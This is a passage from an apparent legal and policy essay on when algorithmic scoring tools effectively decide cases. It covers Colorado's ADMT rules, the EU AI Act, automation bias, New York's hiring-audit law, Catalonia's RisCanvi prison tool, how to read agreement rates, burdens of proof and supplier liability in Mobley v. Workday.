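The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) then invited comments on two definitions of a minor, or "de minimis", factor. Under the first, a factor is minor only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental, and it does not become minor merely because other factors mattered more. Under the second, an output may be minor if independent factors played a significantly larger role. Suppose a loan officer sees a poor credit score but refuses the loan mainly because the applicant has just lost her job. The first definition would probably bring the score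 within the Act, while under the second the bank could argue that the score was minor because the lost job mattered far more.

Business groups wanted a narrower rule. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked the state to tighten the threshold and pointed to California's. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wanted the rules to focus on human involvement and to recognise that sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision.

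The revised draft of 6 October moved partway towards California's standard but included a presumption of influence that an organisation has to rebut, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that the law would presume a tool's output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the decision was consistent with it. The same presumption would apply if the tool screened the information that the decision-maker saw.

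To rebut the presumption, the organisation can show, for instance, that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence and had the expertise and authority to decide otherwise. Other factors include whether the organisation tells staff in internal documents to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the tool processes data that a person could not reasonably review. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an example from the draft in which the presumption applies to a tool that scores employees for promotion, even if the manager also interviews all of them and reads their files.

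Agreement with a good tool is weak evidence that the tool influenced the decision. But the presumption only determines who must produce the evidence, and the employer has it. The organisation would then carry the burden of proof that worried Simoncini, rather than the affected person.

The Act helps the person affected only indirectly, however, because the attorney general enforces it and individuals have no right to sue. The department also stated in its October letter that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, although the statute lists public benefits among the decisions it covers. On that reading, the Act would not help Mrs Dunn if she lived in Denver and a public office ran her housing allowance.

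The department adopted final rules on 19 November 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that a tool may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews its output, or if the organisation uses the tool to filter or narrow the information considered. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. A court order described in Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) gives xAI 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act, and bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

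### The EU AI Act, step by step

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate machinery or toys. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Working out which duties apply to a decision-support system takes several steps.

The software must first be an AI system, roughly meaning that it infers from data how to produce its output. Software that only applies rules written entirely by people does not qualify. The Polish profiling program assigned fixed points to each answer, so it probably would not have been an AI system, although it determined what help hundreds of thousands of people could receive. Canada's directive, however, expressly covers rules-based systems.

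The system must then have a high-risk use. Some systems qualify because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Decision-support tools qualify mainly through a list in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, access to education, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, asylum and migration, and several uses by police and courts. Before the Act passed, the European Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

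A listed system can still escape under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. This applies if the provider intends the system for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into a table
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
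- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, as when a program checks whether a teacher has marked unusually harshly, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a task that prepares for an assessment, such as translating or indexing documents

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so the software that rated Mrs Dunn would be high-risk even if officials mostly ignored it. The phrase "materially influencing" therefore matters mainly for tools that prepare the file, rather than tools that score individuals. Suppose the benefits office replaced the score with a program that summarises each claimant's documents, and the summary left out the letter about the payday. The program's provider could classify summarising as a preparatory task, even though the omission might decide the outcome just as the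 score did. Simoncini's indirect route, in which software supplies what a person knows, largely falls within this exemption.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before it sells the system, but no authority checks them in advance. A national authority can examine the classification later and impose a fine if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by February 2026, but it missed the deadline.

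For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term used in the Act.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers that use such a system to make or assist in making decisions about people must also tell them so. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation.

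These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A European benefits office that uses a high-risk scoring tool still has to comply with data protection law and its national public law, but does not have to arrange oversight under the Act until December 2027.

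### A duty to make people aware of a bias

Laws seldom name a psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to do so. The Commission's 2021 draft already mentioned automation bias, and the legislative history offers little explanation for it. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that the legislature may have considered following a wrong recommendation worse than rejecting a right one. If so, providers have an incentive to design systems that make people too sceptical, and those people could reject claimants' valid applications that the software had correctly approved.

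The duty falls on the provider, but the deployer controls many causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the benefits office assigns Keller forty files a day and requires him to get approval for an override. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers training and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that the deployer must also make its staff aware of the bias to the extent that the deployer controls its causes. They call this reading plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

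Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual does not satisfy the duty, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour would not achieve that. Providers may well treat such a warning as enough. The experimental evidence supports Laux and Ruschemeier's concern, since neither the on-screen reminder to Skitka's students nor the training of the physicians in Pakistan prevented errors from automation bias. Lack of awareness is also not always the problem. Polish counsellors doubted the program's results but lacked the time or protection to change them. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for stopping at awareness, because measures such as a lighter workload can reduce the bias without making anybody more aware of it.

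Enforcement is also difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Criminal courts regularly infer intent from conduct, but one wrong decision rarely shows that a person relied too heavily on a machine. Keller, for example, might have confirmed the suspension because he misread a payslip. An authority could reconstruct the office's working conditions and test officials in an experiment, but this would be expensive and slow. There is no standardised test for automation bias, and psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious prejudice predicts behaviour.

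Even an authority that can examine many decisions may not know which were right. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example about job interviews. A provider states that its tool selects people from every group at a rate at least 80 per cent of that for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women. The women's rate of 30 per cent is only 75 per cent of the men's rate of 40 per cent, which breaches the provider's standard. But one more woman would have made the numbers equal, so an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness. EU discrimination law also does not depend on the 80 per cent figure. If the overseer accepts the tool's list, nobody can easily tell whether this was sound judgement or deference. The difficulty is greater in court, where there is no independent standard for the correct judgment, only another court's view.

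Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only workable evidence for now. A psychologist could examine what the provider told the overseers, how the screen presented the output, and whether time stamps show that the overseers decided too quickly to have checked it. Laux and Ruschemeier also want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies.

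That would help most with systems that providers accept as high-risk. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) has none of these duties, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the exemption takes no account of automation bias. A provider may honestly intend its system only to support a person's decision, but the person may follow it without thinking. The profiling rule closes much of this gap for scoring tools, but not for tools that sort, summarise or compare documents without evaluating a person.

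### The advantage of calling a tool an aid

As with SCHUFA's credit scores, a threshold based on influence gives an organisation a reason to understate its tool's role. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes how the UK Home Office used software between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers examined higher-risk applicants more closely. When two campaigning organisations challenged the system as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

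The description may have been accurate, since officers made every decision. But an applicant who faces closer scrutiny is more likely to be refused than an identical applicant whose file gets a quick look. Under SIFMA's argument about sorting cases for human review, Colorado's Act would not have covered such a tool. The Act's text excludes administrative routing only where it does not materially influence access to a service, so it might or might not cover a tool like the British one.

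An organisation can also add a reviewer to stay below a threshold, and California's test encourages this. Applicants benefit only if the reviewer actually analyses their cases.

### Compliance with New York City's hiring law

New York City has the longest experience with a threshold of this kind. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

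The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human decision. A score that counts for 40 per cent alongside an interview that counts for 60 per cent therefore falls outside the law.

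In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 per cent).

These figures do not show that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have concluded that a manager's judgement kept the tools below the threshold. Others may have ignored the law, or published documents that the students missed. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, because an employer that considers itself exempt need not say so or give reasons. Wright and colleagues call this lack of evidence about whether employers are complying "null compliance".

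*Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, supports the second explanation. They spoke to auditors and other people working with the law, and concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The interviewees knew the market well but were not a random sample of employers, so the study is better evidence of how companies reasoned than of how many reasoned that way.

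The city did little to test these claims. The New York State Comptroller's office, in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because candidates who receive no notice do not know they have anything to complain about.

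Local Law 144 is therefore good evidence that the public learns little when employers decide for themselves whether they meet a law's threshold. It is weaker evidence on whether employers changed how they hire, because a manager who began to read applications properly to stay outside the law would look the same in the students' data as one who ignored it.

### A hiring tool whose influence grows

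Suppose a courier company hires depot managers in New York, Denver, Los Angeles and Milan, and receives 400 applications a year in each city. It buys an AI system that scores each application from 0 to 100. A recruiter first reads each application and grades it out of 100. The computer then combines the two, weighting the grade at 60 per cent and the score at 40. The 40 applicants with the highest totals get an interview.

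In the first year, the recruiters' grades range from 20 to 90, so they can move an applicant's total by up to 42 points. The software's scores range from 10 to 95 and can move it by up to 34, which gives the recruiters slightly more influence.

By the third year, the recruiters are busier and give almost every application a grade between 70 and 75. Their grades now move the total by at most three points, while the software's scores still move it by 34. The software's score therefore decides who gets an interview, although neither the company's formula nor the software has changed. In the fifth year, the recruiters sort the applications by score and read only the top 80. The software alone has rejected the other 320 applicants.

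| Rule | First year | Third year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Outside, because the grade has more weight | Probably still outside, because the formal weights are the same | Within, because the company relies solely on the score for 320 people |
| California | Outside, because recruiters analyse each application | Doubtful, depending on how closely they still read | Within, at least for the 320 |
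| Colorado | Within, because the score counts for 40 per cent | Within | Within |
| EU AI Act, once its duties apply | High-risk, because the system profiles applicants | High-risk | High-risk |

The third year is the most revealing because the score has almost complete control but ranks second in the documents. New York's rule refers to weights, which an employer can set on paper, and a bias audit would not begin until the recruiters had stopped reading most applications. Colorado's lower threshold and the EU's list of uses avoid this problem by covering the tool from the start, but they also burden a company whose recruiters continue to read everything carefully.

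Once the company has concluded that its tool is exempt, none of the four would require it to check whether that has changed. But in New York and California, a tool falls within the rules as soon as the way people use it meets the definition, so the company would be breaking the law in the fifth year without having made any new decision.

The provisions on change focus on changes to the product. In Colorado, a developer must tell its customers about a material update, which the Act defines as a new version or setting likely to affect the tool's output, performance or intended use. Recruiters reading less of each application would not count as an update. Under the EU's Act, a company that gives an exempt system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. This rule would apply if the courier company had bought a program that only converted CVs into a table and then began using it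 to rank applicants. It would not clearly apply if recruiters gradually stopped opening the CVs and relied on the table, because the intended purpose would be the same.

Canada comes closest to imposing a duty to reclassify. Federal departments must review their impact assessments on a schedule, and also when a system's functionality or scope changes. A scheduled review could detect that officials have stopped reading files if reviewers examine how officials work as well as the software. A change in the recruiters' habits would not alter the system's functionality or scope, so it would not trigger an earlier review.

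## Showing that the tool decided, and what follows

When Mrs Dunn complained, the benefits office answered that the score had been one factor among several. To prove otherwise, she would need evidence of how its officials treat scores, most obviously how often they agree with them. The Catalan prison service puts the agreement rate for its own tool, RisCanvi, at 95 per cent or more. That rate alone does not show that the tool decides, as a critic might argue, or that the tool is good, as the service might argue.

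### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes the routine. Every six months, psychologists, lawyers, educators and social workers gather information about each prisoner and record it under a list of risk factors. A fixed formula, with no machine learning, turns the entries into a separate risk level for each of five kinds of behaviour: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of a sentence or leave, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. About 100 of the 750 staff who work with the tool are validators, who check the entries and confirm or change the levels.

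The designers first intended RisCanvi for violent offenders. Most prisoners had committed less serious crimes, so the team adapted the tool to assess everyone. The full version has 43 factors and takes a lot of staff time, so they added a short version with ten. Staff use the full version for all violent offenders and for anyone the short version rates as high risk. According to Desmarais in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, RisCanvi affected about 7,713 people by 2022. Its results feed into decisions on prison leave, transfers and parole.

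Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the result guides decisions but does not determine them, and that it matches what the validators decide "in 95% of cases, if not more". His figure therefore concerns the recorded risk level, and a prisoner rated high may still get leave if staff propose a plan for managing the risk.

Lorena Alemán Aróstegui, a criminal law researcher, interviewed staff at two prisons, department officials, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers about how they arrive at that level, in 20 interviews reported in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (2023). Under the official manual, teams should assess the risk factors together. Nearly all the staff said that the validator did it alone, for lack of time, and validators usually have no direct contact with the prisoner.

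Some of the agreement is only apparent. Several staff members said they sometimes disagreed with a result but left it unchanged, because they thought it mattered little or because they had entered the information correctly and saw no reason to change the output. One validator who disagrees with a level first looks for entries she can revise, and changes the level directly only if that fails. Two interviewees said that staff sometimes word an entry to push the result in a particular direction. As with the Polish profiles, the statistics would count all of these cases as agreement, although in some of them the staff influenced the tool.

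A rating that staff privately doubt can still count against the person later. One appeal judge reasoned that a high rating must mean something if the team could have lowered it and did not. Prosecutors said they could not overlook a high rating and often opposed leave because of it. An educator admitted that a high rating "slows you down a bit", since people would call the team fools if the leave went wrong.

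### Why a prisoner can hardly contest the result

All the prison staff Alemán Aróstegui interviewed said they did not tell prisoners about RisCanvi, and most believed many prisoners had never heard of it. Reports to the court do include the result, sometimes only as a row of five letters, one for each risk. One psychologist said staff could not explain or question a result because they did not know how the formula weighted the factors. A defence lawyer had asked the team several times to show how it reached a result, and each time the team replied that the report already contained everything.

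Prisoners who challenge the algorithm also face a legal obstacle, because judges regard the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the official decision-maker. Alejandro Huergo, a law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 of the GDPR has "a big hole" for such cases. Prisons fall largely under the separate EU directive on criminal justice data, whose right of access does not expressly include the logic of an automated decision.

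Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, describes judges as almost completely deferential to RisCanvi and cites Alemán Aróstegui's study in support. But the interviews in that study are more mixed. The three judges said they weighed the risk level together with the rest of the report, and one thought a refusal based on RisCanvi alone would lack proper reasons. Judges may overestimate their own independence, but the defence lawyers also said that prison staff often proposed leave despite a high risk level. The lawyers worried more about prosecutors and the judges who followed them.

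### What 95 per cent agreement proves

An agreement rate means little until one knows how often staff would have reached the same result without the tool. Let A1 be the agreement rate when staff see the output, and A0 the rate at which their decisions would match it if they did not see it. If seeing the output never creates a disagreement, the share of would-be disagreements that disappear is

(A1 − A0) / (1 − A0)

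Suppose that staff assess 1,000 prisoners and agree with the tool in 950 cases. The table shows what this could mean.

| Agreement without seeing the output (A0) | Would-be disagreements | Disagreements left after seeing it | Share that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 80% | 200 | 50 | 75% |
| 60% | 400 | 50 | 87.5% |

The same 95 per cent agreement could occur whether the tool changed nobody's mind or removed seven out of eight disagreements. Camps's statement doesn't show which row applies to Catalonia.

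A0 can be high even when the tool has no influence on staff. If the tool rates 90 per cent of prisoners as low risk, and staff independently rate 90 per cent as low risk, the two will agree in 82 per cent of cases, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Most of that agreement comes from prisoners whom both rate as low risk. Calculating the rates separately for prisoners whom the tool rates as high risk would be more useful, because they have the most to lose.

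The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that seeing the output never causes anyone to disagree with it. In reality, a member of staff who distrusts the tool might reject a level that she would have chosen herself. Suppose A0 is 90 per cent and seeing the output turns 2 per cent of those agreements into disagreements. For agreement to reach 95 per cent, the output must also have turned 68 per cent of the would-be disagreements into agreements, not the 50 per cent that the formula gives.

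Staff who dropped a disagreement with the tool may also have been correcting their own mistake after seeing a better estimate, and only later outcomes can show how often that happened. RisCanvi's record is uneven. An official report from 2014 found that it had rated 77 per cent of those who reoffended as medium or high risk, but because few prisoners reoffended, about 82 per cent of its medium and high ratings were false alarms. The department later adjusted the cut-offs to reduce false alarms. According to Martínez Cristóbal, an audit by the firm Dribia, published in 2024, found that the full version missed 72 per cent of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently.

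These figures matter to the dispute about influence because a tool that makes many errors gives careful staff many reasons to disagree with it. They do not settle the dispute, because violent reoffending is hard to predict and staff working alone might miss the same people.

An individual prisoner's case is weaker than the table suggests. In the last row, the tool removed 87.5 per cent of disagreements. Of the 950 decisions that match the output, 600 would have matched it anyway and 350 would not. A prisoner who knows only that the decision matched the output has a 37 per cent chance of being among the 350. That prisoner loses in a court that asks whether the tool more likely than not changed the decision, even though the tool has nearly eliminated independent judgement in the prison.

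### A baseline that moves

A0 is hard to measure once staff have worked with a tool for years, because hiding its output does not remove what they have learned from earlier cases. Catalan officials tell prison teams to begin every case with RisCanvi and base the prisoner's treatment plan on its results. A psychologist who has done this for ten years will probably look for the same 43 factors even when the output is hidden. In the experiment by Portela and colleagues, participants' first estimates moved towards the algorithm's within 11 cases.

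Suppose A0 was 60 per cent before the tool arrived, but staff have since adopted its approach, so a test today gives 85 per cent. With A1 at 95 per cent, the formula gives 67 per cent instead of 87.5. The result leaves out much of the tool's influence, which is now part of the baseline.

The error can also go in the other direction. Staff who have lost practice, or who pay less attention when the tool is off, may make more random mistakes alone. Their decisions would then match the tool's output less often, A0 would fall, and the tool would seem to have changed more decisions than it did when it was new. The best baseline is one the organisation records before it switches the tool on. If it has no such record, it could ask people from a service without the tool to assess the same files, though they may work under different rules.

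### The Dane County experiment and other measures

An organisation can measure A0 by withholding the output in randomly chosen cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that estimates whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. At the first hearing, a judge must either release the person without payment or set cash bail. The judge received the PSA's results only in randomly chosen cases, but the researchers computed its recommendation in every case, so they could compare the recommendation with decisions it had not directly influenced.

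*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported early results and found that providing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though there were signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the judge's choice matched the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases without the PSA and about 76 per cent with it. By the formula above, roughly a fifth of the would-be disagreements disappeared. The judge still departed from the tool in almost a quarter of cases, and when they differed the tool was usually harsher.

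The design is the most convincing way to show influence, but the study covered one county, and the judge deciding one case without the PSA had seen it in others. The result fits the wider research on criminal courts that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review in *Man and machine*. They conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. However, findings about judges are a poor guide to the behaviour of benefits clerks or prison staff, who have less time and less independence.

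A change to a tool can help show whether staff are following its output. When the Catalan department moved RisCanvi's cut-offs, some prisoners were given a different risk level although nothing about them had changed. If the validators agreed with the tool in 95 per cent of cases both before and after, they were probably following the label. Gemma Galdon Clavell, whose company Eticas carried out an external audit of RisCanvi, told Euronews that nobody measures how staff handle the tool's suggestions.

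Planted errors test the same thing more directly, as in the experiments on students and radiologists. A benefits office could insert a few files with scores that plainly contradict the documents and count how many officials notice. It would have to stop the resulting decisions before they reached anyone, and staff who heard about the test might be more careful for a while.

Time per case is easier to collect. An official who confirms a recommendation 15 seconds after opening a 30-page file has not read it. Longer times are weaker evidence, because an official may leave a file open without reading it. Recorded reasons help if they mention information the tool did not have, such as a letter, but are almost useless if every notice contains the same sentence.

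An override rate cannot be interpreted without first checking which overrides the rules allow. Spanish police use VioGén, a system that rates the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Martínez Cristóbal cites an outside audit that found officers had changed only about 5 per cent of ratings. But he also reports that officers may raise a rating but not lower it. Officers who think a rating is too high must leave it unchanged, so some of the other 95 per cent reflects this restriction rather than agreement.

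### What the affected person can find out

All these measures require the organisation's internal data. Mrs Dunn has her notice, and perhaps a record of her score. She does not know how many claimants received a high score, how many of them kept their allowance, or how long Mr Keller spent on her file. Different rights give access to different parts of this evidence.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice explained the GDPR's duty to disclose the logic of automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Showing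 how different data would have changed the result may be enough.

If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see.

This could be very useful to Mrs Dunn. If the office had to tell her that a normal payday would have brought the score from 87 down to 30, she could point to her letter. But the explanation covers only the score, not how Keller used it. The duty also applies mainly to solely automated decisions, so the office could reply that an official had decided and that it owed her no such explanation. She would then need to show that the tool determined the result to get information that might help her show it. SCHUFA would help her where officials "draw strongly" on a score, but she would still need some evidence that they do.

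Article 86 of the EU AI Act avoids this circle. Its central duty, as Douglas (2025) sets out in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, is for the deployer to explain what part the system played in the decision and what the decision mainly rests on. The right to this explanation covers decisions that an organisation bases on a listed high-risk system's output, including those in which a person takes part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

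It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027, because it depends on rules for high-risk systems that the EU has postponed. A tool that uses a simple fixed formula may also fall outside the Act's definition of AI. An office can also describe a tool's role in general terms, for example by saying that officials consider the score along with other information, without giving any figures.

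Douglas has a more basic doubt about a right to an explanation, which he concludes works only with interpretable models. When a model is too complex for anyone to trace how it reached a result, engineers use separate methods to approximate the reasons, and these can be wrong. This problem does not excuse the Catalan prisons, since RisCanvi's formula is simple enough to explain. It is obscure because of what the department tells its staff.

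Agreement rates are not personal data about one claimant, so a request for her own file will rarely produce them, but a freedom of information request can. Panoptykon obtained its figures on Polish job centres this way, as did the New York Civil Liberties Union the records behind *Velesaca*. Freedom of information laws generally apply only to public bodies. An office may also truthfully answer that it has never calculated the rate, so it is better to request the raw fields, such as the score, the decision and the time of each, without names.

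In a lawsuit, a court can go further and order a private company to hand over documents. Disclosure in American cases is particularly broad and can cover instructions to staff, internal tests and logs. But claimants get it only after filing a claim that a judge considers plausible, and it costs more than a lost housing allowance is worth, so it suits group actions better than individual ones.

### Moving the burden of proof

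If only the organisation can produce the evidence, there is a good case for making it bear some of the burden of proof. The GDPR already requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles. The difficulty is deciding what should trigger and discharge the burden.

Simoncini would let the decision-maker discharge it either by giving his own reasons for following the tool or by explaining the tool's logic. Keller's office could get a perfect account of the formula from its supplier although Keller never opened the letter. That account would help Mrs Dunn contest the score, but it would not show whether he had exercised his own judgement. Asking for Keller's own reasons is the better test, especially if they date from the time of the decision. Reasons given later may be written by the office's lawyers after she sues, or come from a sincere official who remembers a review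 that did not happen.

Even reasons written at the time of a decision can be uninformative. A Catalan validator could justify a prisoner's high rating by citing a violent history that the formula has already counted. A court could ask what the official knew about the person beyond the tool's inputs and why it did not change the result. Recording this would take a few minutes per case, and an office could require it only for harmful decisions, which are a minority in many benefits schemes.

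The Amsterdam ruling on Uber's fraud checks and the presumption in Colorado's draft rules both spare the claimant most of the work of proving that the tool made the decision. But Colorado's presumption also applies to every careful reviewer who agrees with a sound score, and each must then produce evidence to rebut it.

Discrimination law suggests a narrower trigger for shifting the burden of proof. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system and a woman showed that women earned less on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. By analogy, a claimant could show that nearly everyone with a high score loses the benefit and that the office does not explain its decisions. The office would then have to show independent judgement, for instance with time records, its own reasons, or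 a test in which officials decided without the score. No court has yet adopted such a rule for decision-support tools.

A fixed threshold, such as a presumption that the tool decided when agreement exceeds 95 per cent, would be simple but easy to manipulate. A manager could tell officials to reject every tenth recommendation, which would lower the rate without improving any decisions. The organisation should also be able to respond to a high agreement rate by showing that A0 is high. This would reward offices that test their staff without the tool, and an office that had never done so would have little reason to complain that the claimant lacked the figures.

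### Annulment and the second decision

If the court finds that the official failed to exercise discretion in Mrs Dunn's case, it will usually annul the decision and send the case back, since it may not exercise the discretion itself. German courts, for example, can order the authority to decide again in line with the court's view of the law. Mrs Dunn would normally get her allowance back in the meantime, but the second decision may be the same.

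Annulment is not certain. Since 2015, English courts have had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error, except in cases of exceptional public interest. An office could argue that its score was accurate and that a careful official would also have suspended the payment. Mrs Dunn could answer by pointing to her overlooked letter. A claimant with no such document would find that argument harder to answer, even if her official had clearly followed the score.

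If the case returns to an official who sees the same score, the formula gives a rough idea of the risk. Suppose an office suspended 100 people's payments after seeing the tool's output, and an unaided official would have continued them all. If the tool normally removes 87.5 per cent of would-be disagreements, and the second official is as susceptible as the first, about 87 or 88 of those people will lose their payments again. If it removes 50 per cent, half will. Assigning a different official does little on its own, as Skitka's results with pairs of students suggest.

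The court's judgment may change those odds. If the court finds that the office ignored a letter about a payday, the second official will read the letter and will probably not defer to the score. The fresh decision then cures the defect, even though the official can still see the score of 87. A fresh decision is much less likely to cure the defect if the court found only that officials routinely defer to the score, because the next official has no new fact to weigh against it.

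The law generally lets the second official look at the score, because the non-exclusivity principle allows a tool to contribute to a decision. Controlling when the official sees the score matters more than banning it. The office could give the file without the score to someone who has not handled the case, and show them the score only after they have recorded a provisional decision with reasons. Participants in Portela and colleagues' experiment worked in this order and usually kept their own estimates. The office should also correct the input, or the next automatic check will flag Mrs Dunn again.

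If a decision on a prisoner's leave is annulled, the fresh decision may rest on the same RisCanvi result unless the team makes a new assessment. According to a defence lawyer whom Alemán Aróstegui interviewed, a result is valid for six months, while the prison boards that consider leave meet every 45 days. The lawyer had sometimes asked for a new assessment. But some factors, such as criminal history, never improve, so a new assessment may give the same level, and the team then has to be willing to change it by hand. Prosecutors said that they sometimes asked teams to do this when a report and a rating contradicted each other.

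Courts can also address how an office works instead of a single case. In New York, Judge Hellerstein ordered ICE to change its practice and extended the monitoring. This approach suits defects in caseloads and approval rules, but it requires a group of claimants, good statistics and a judge willing to follow the matter for years.

### Compensation

Back payments would not cover all of Mrs Dunn's losses, because she fell behind with the rent and may owe late fees. In English law, an unlawful public decision does not by itself entitle a person to damages, and other systems attach conditions such as fault. The GDPR gives a separate claim for financial and non-financial damage. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a claimant must show damage as well as an infringement, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

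A claimant therefore has to show that the infringement caused the loss. If the office would lawfully have suspended the payment anyway, the rent arrears do not result from Keller's failure to exercise judgment. The 37 per cent from the earlier example weakens a claim most at this point, because a claimant who can only point to a general pattern of deference may prove the infringement and still lose on causation. Causation is easier to prove for harm that comes from the unlawful process itself, such as a loss of control over personal data, but awards in German scoring cases have been modest.

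### The supplier's share and *Mobley v. Workday*

An official may answer to a disciplinary board, and the organisation answers to the person affected. The supplier often answers to neither, though it designed the score and may know the most about the tool's errors. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not compensate someone for a refused benefit or job.

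The main case testing a supplier's responsibility is an American discrimination suit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

American employment law binds employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because it was plausible that they had given Workday part of their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. She wrote that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying employers' criteria mechanically. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed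 the claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage whatever its purpose.

This test requires less proof than capture does. Mobley has to show only that Workday took part in selecting people and that its tools disadvantaged a group, not that the software alone decided his applications. Statistics can show such a disadvantage without evidence of what any recruiter was thinking.

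Workday can object that an agent acts under somebody's control, and that employers cannot control a formula they have never seen. Chang replies that the law requires only a right to control, whether or not employers use it, and that they have this right because they can switch features off, override individual results or end the contract. He would treat suppliers as agents if their products score candidates, but not if they only provide a database. A product that only orders or hides information could fall into either group.

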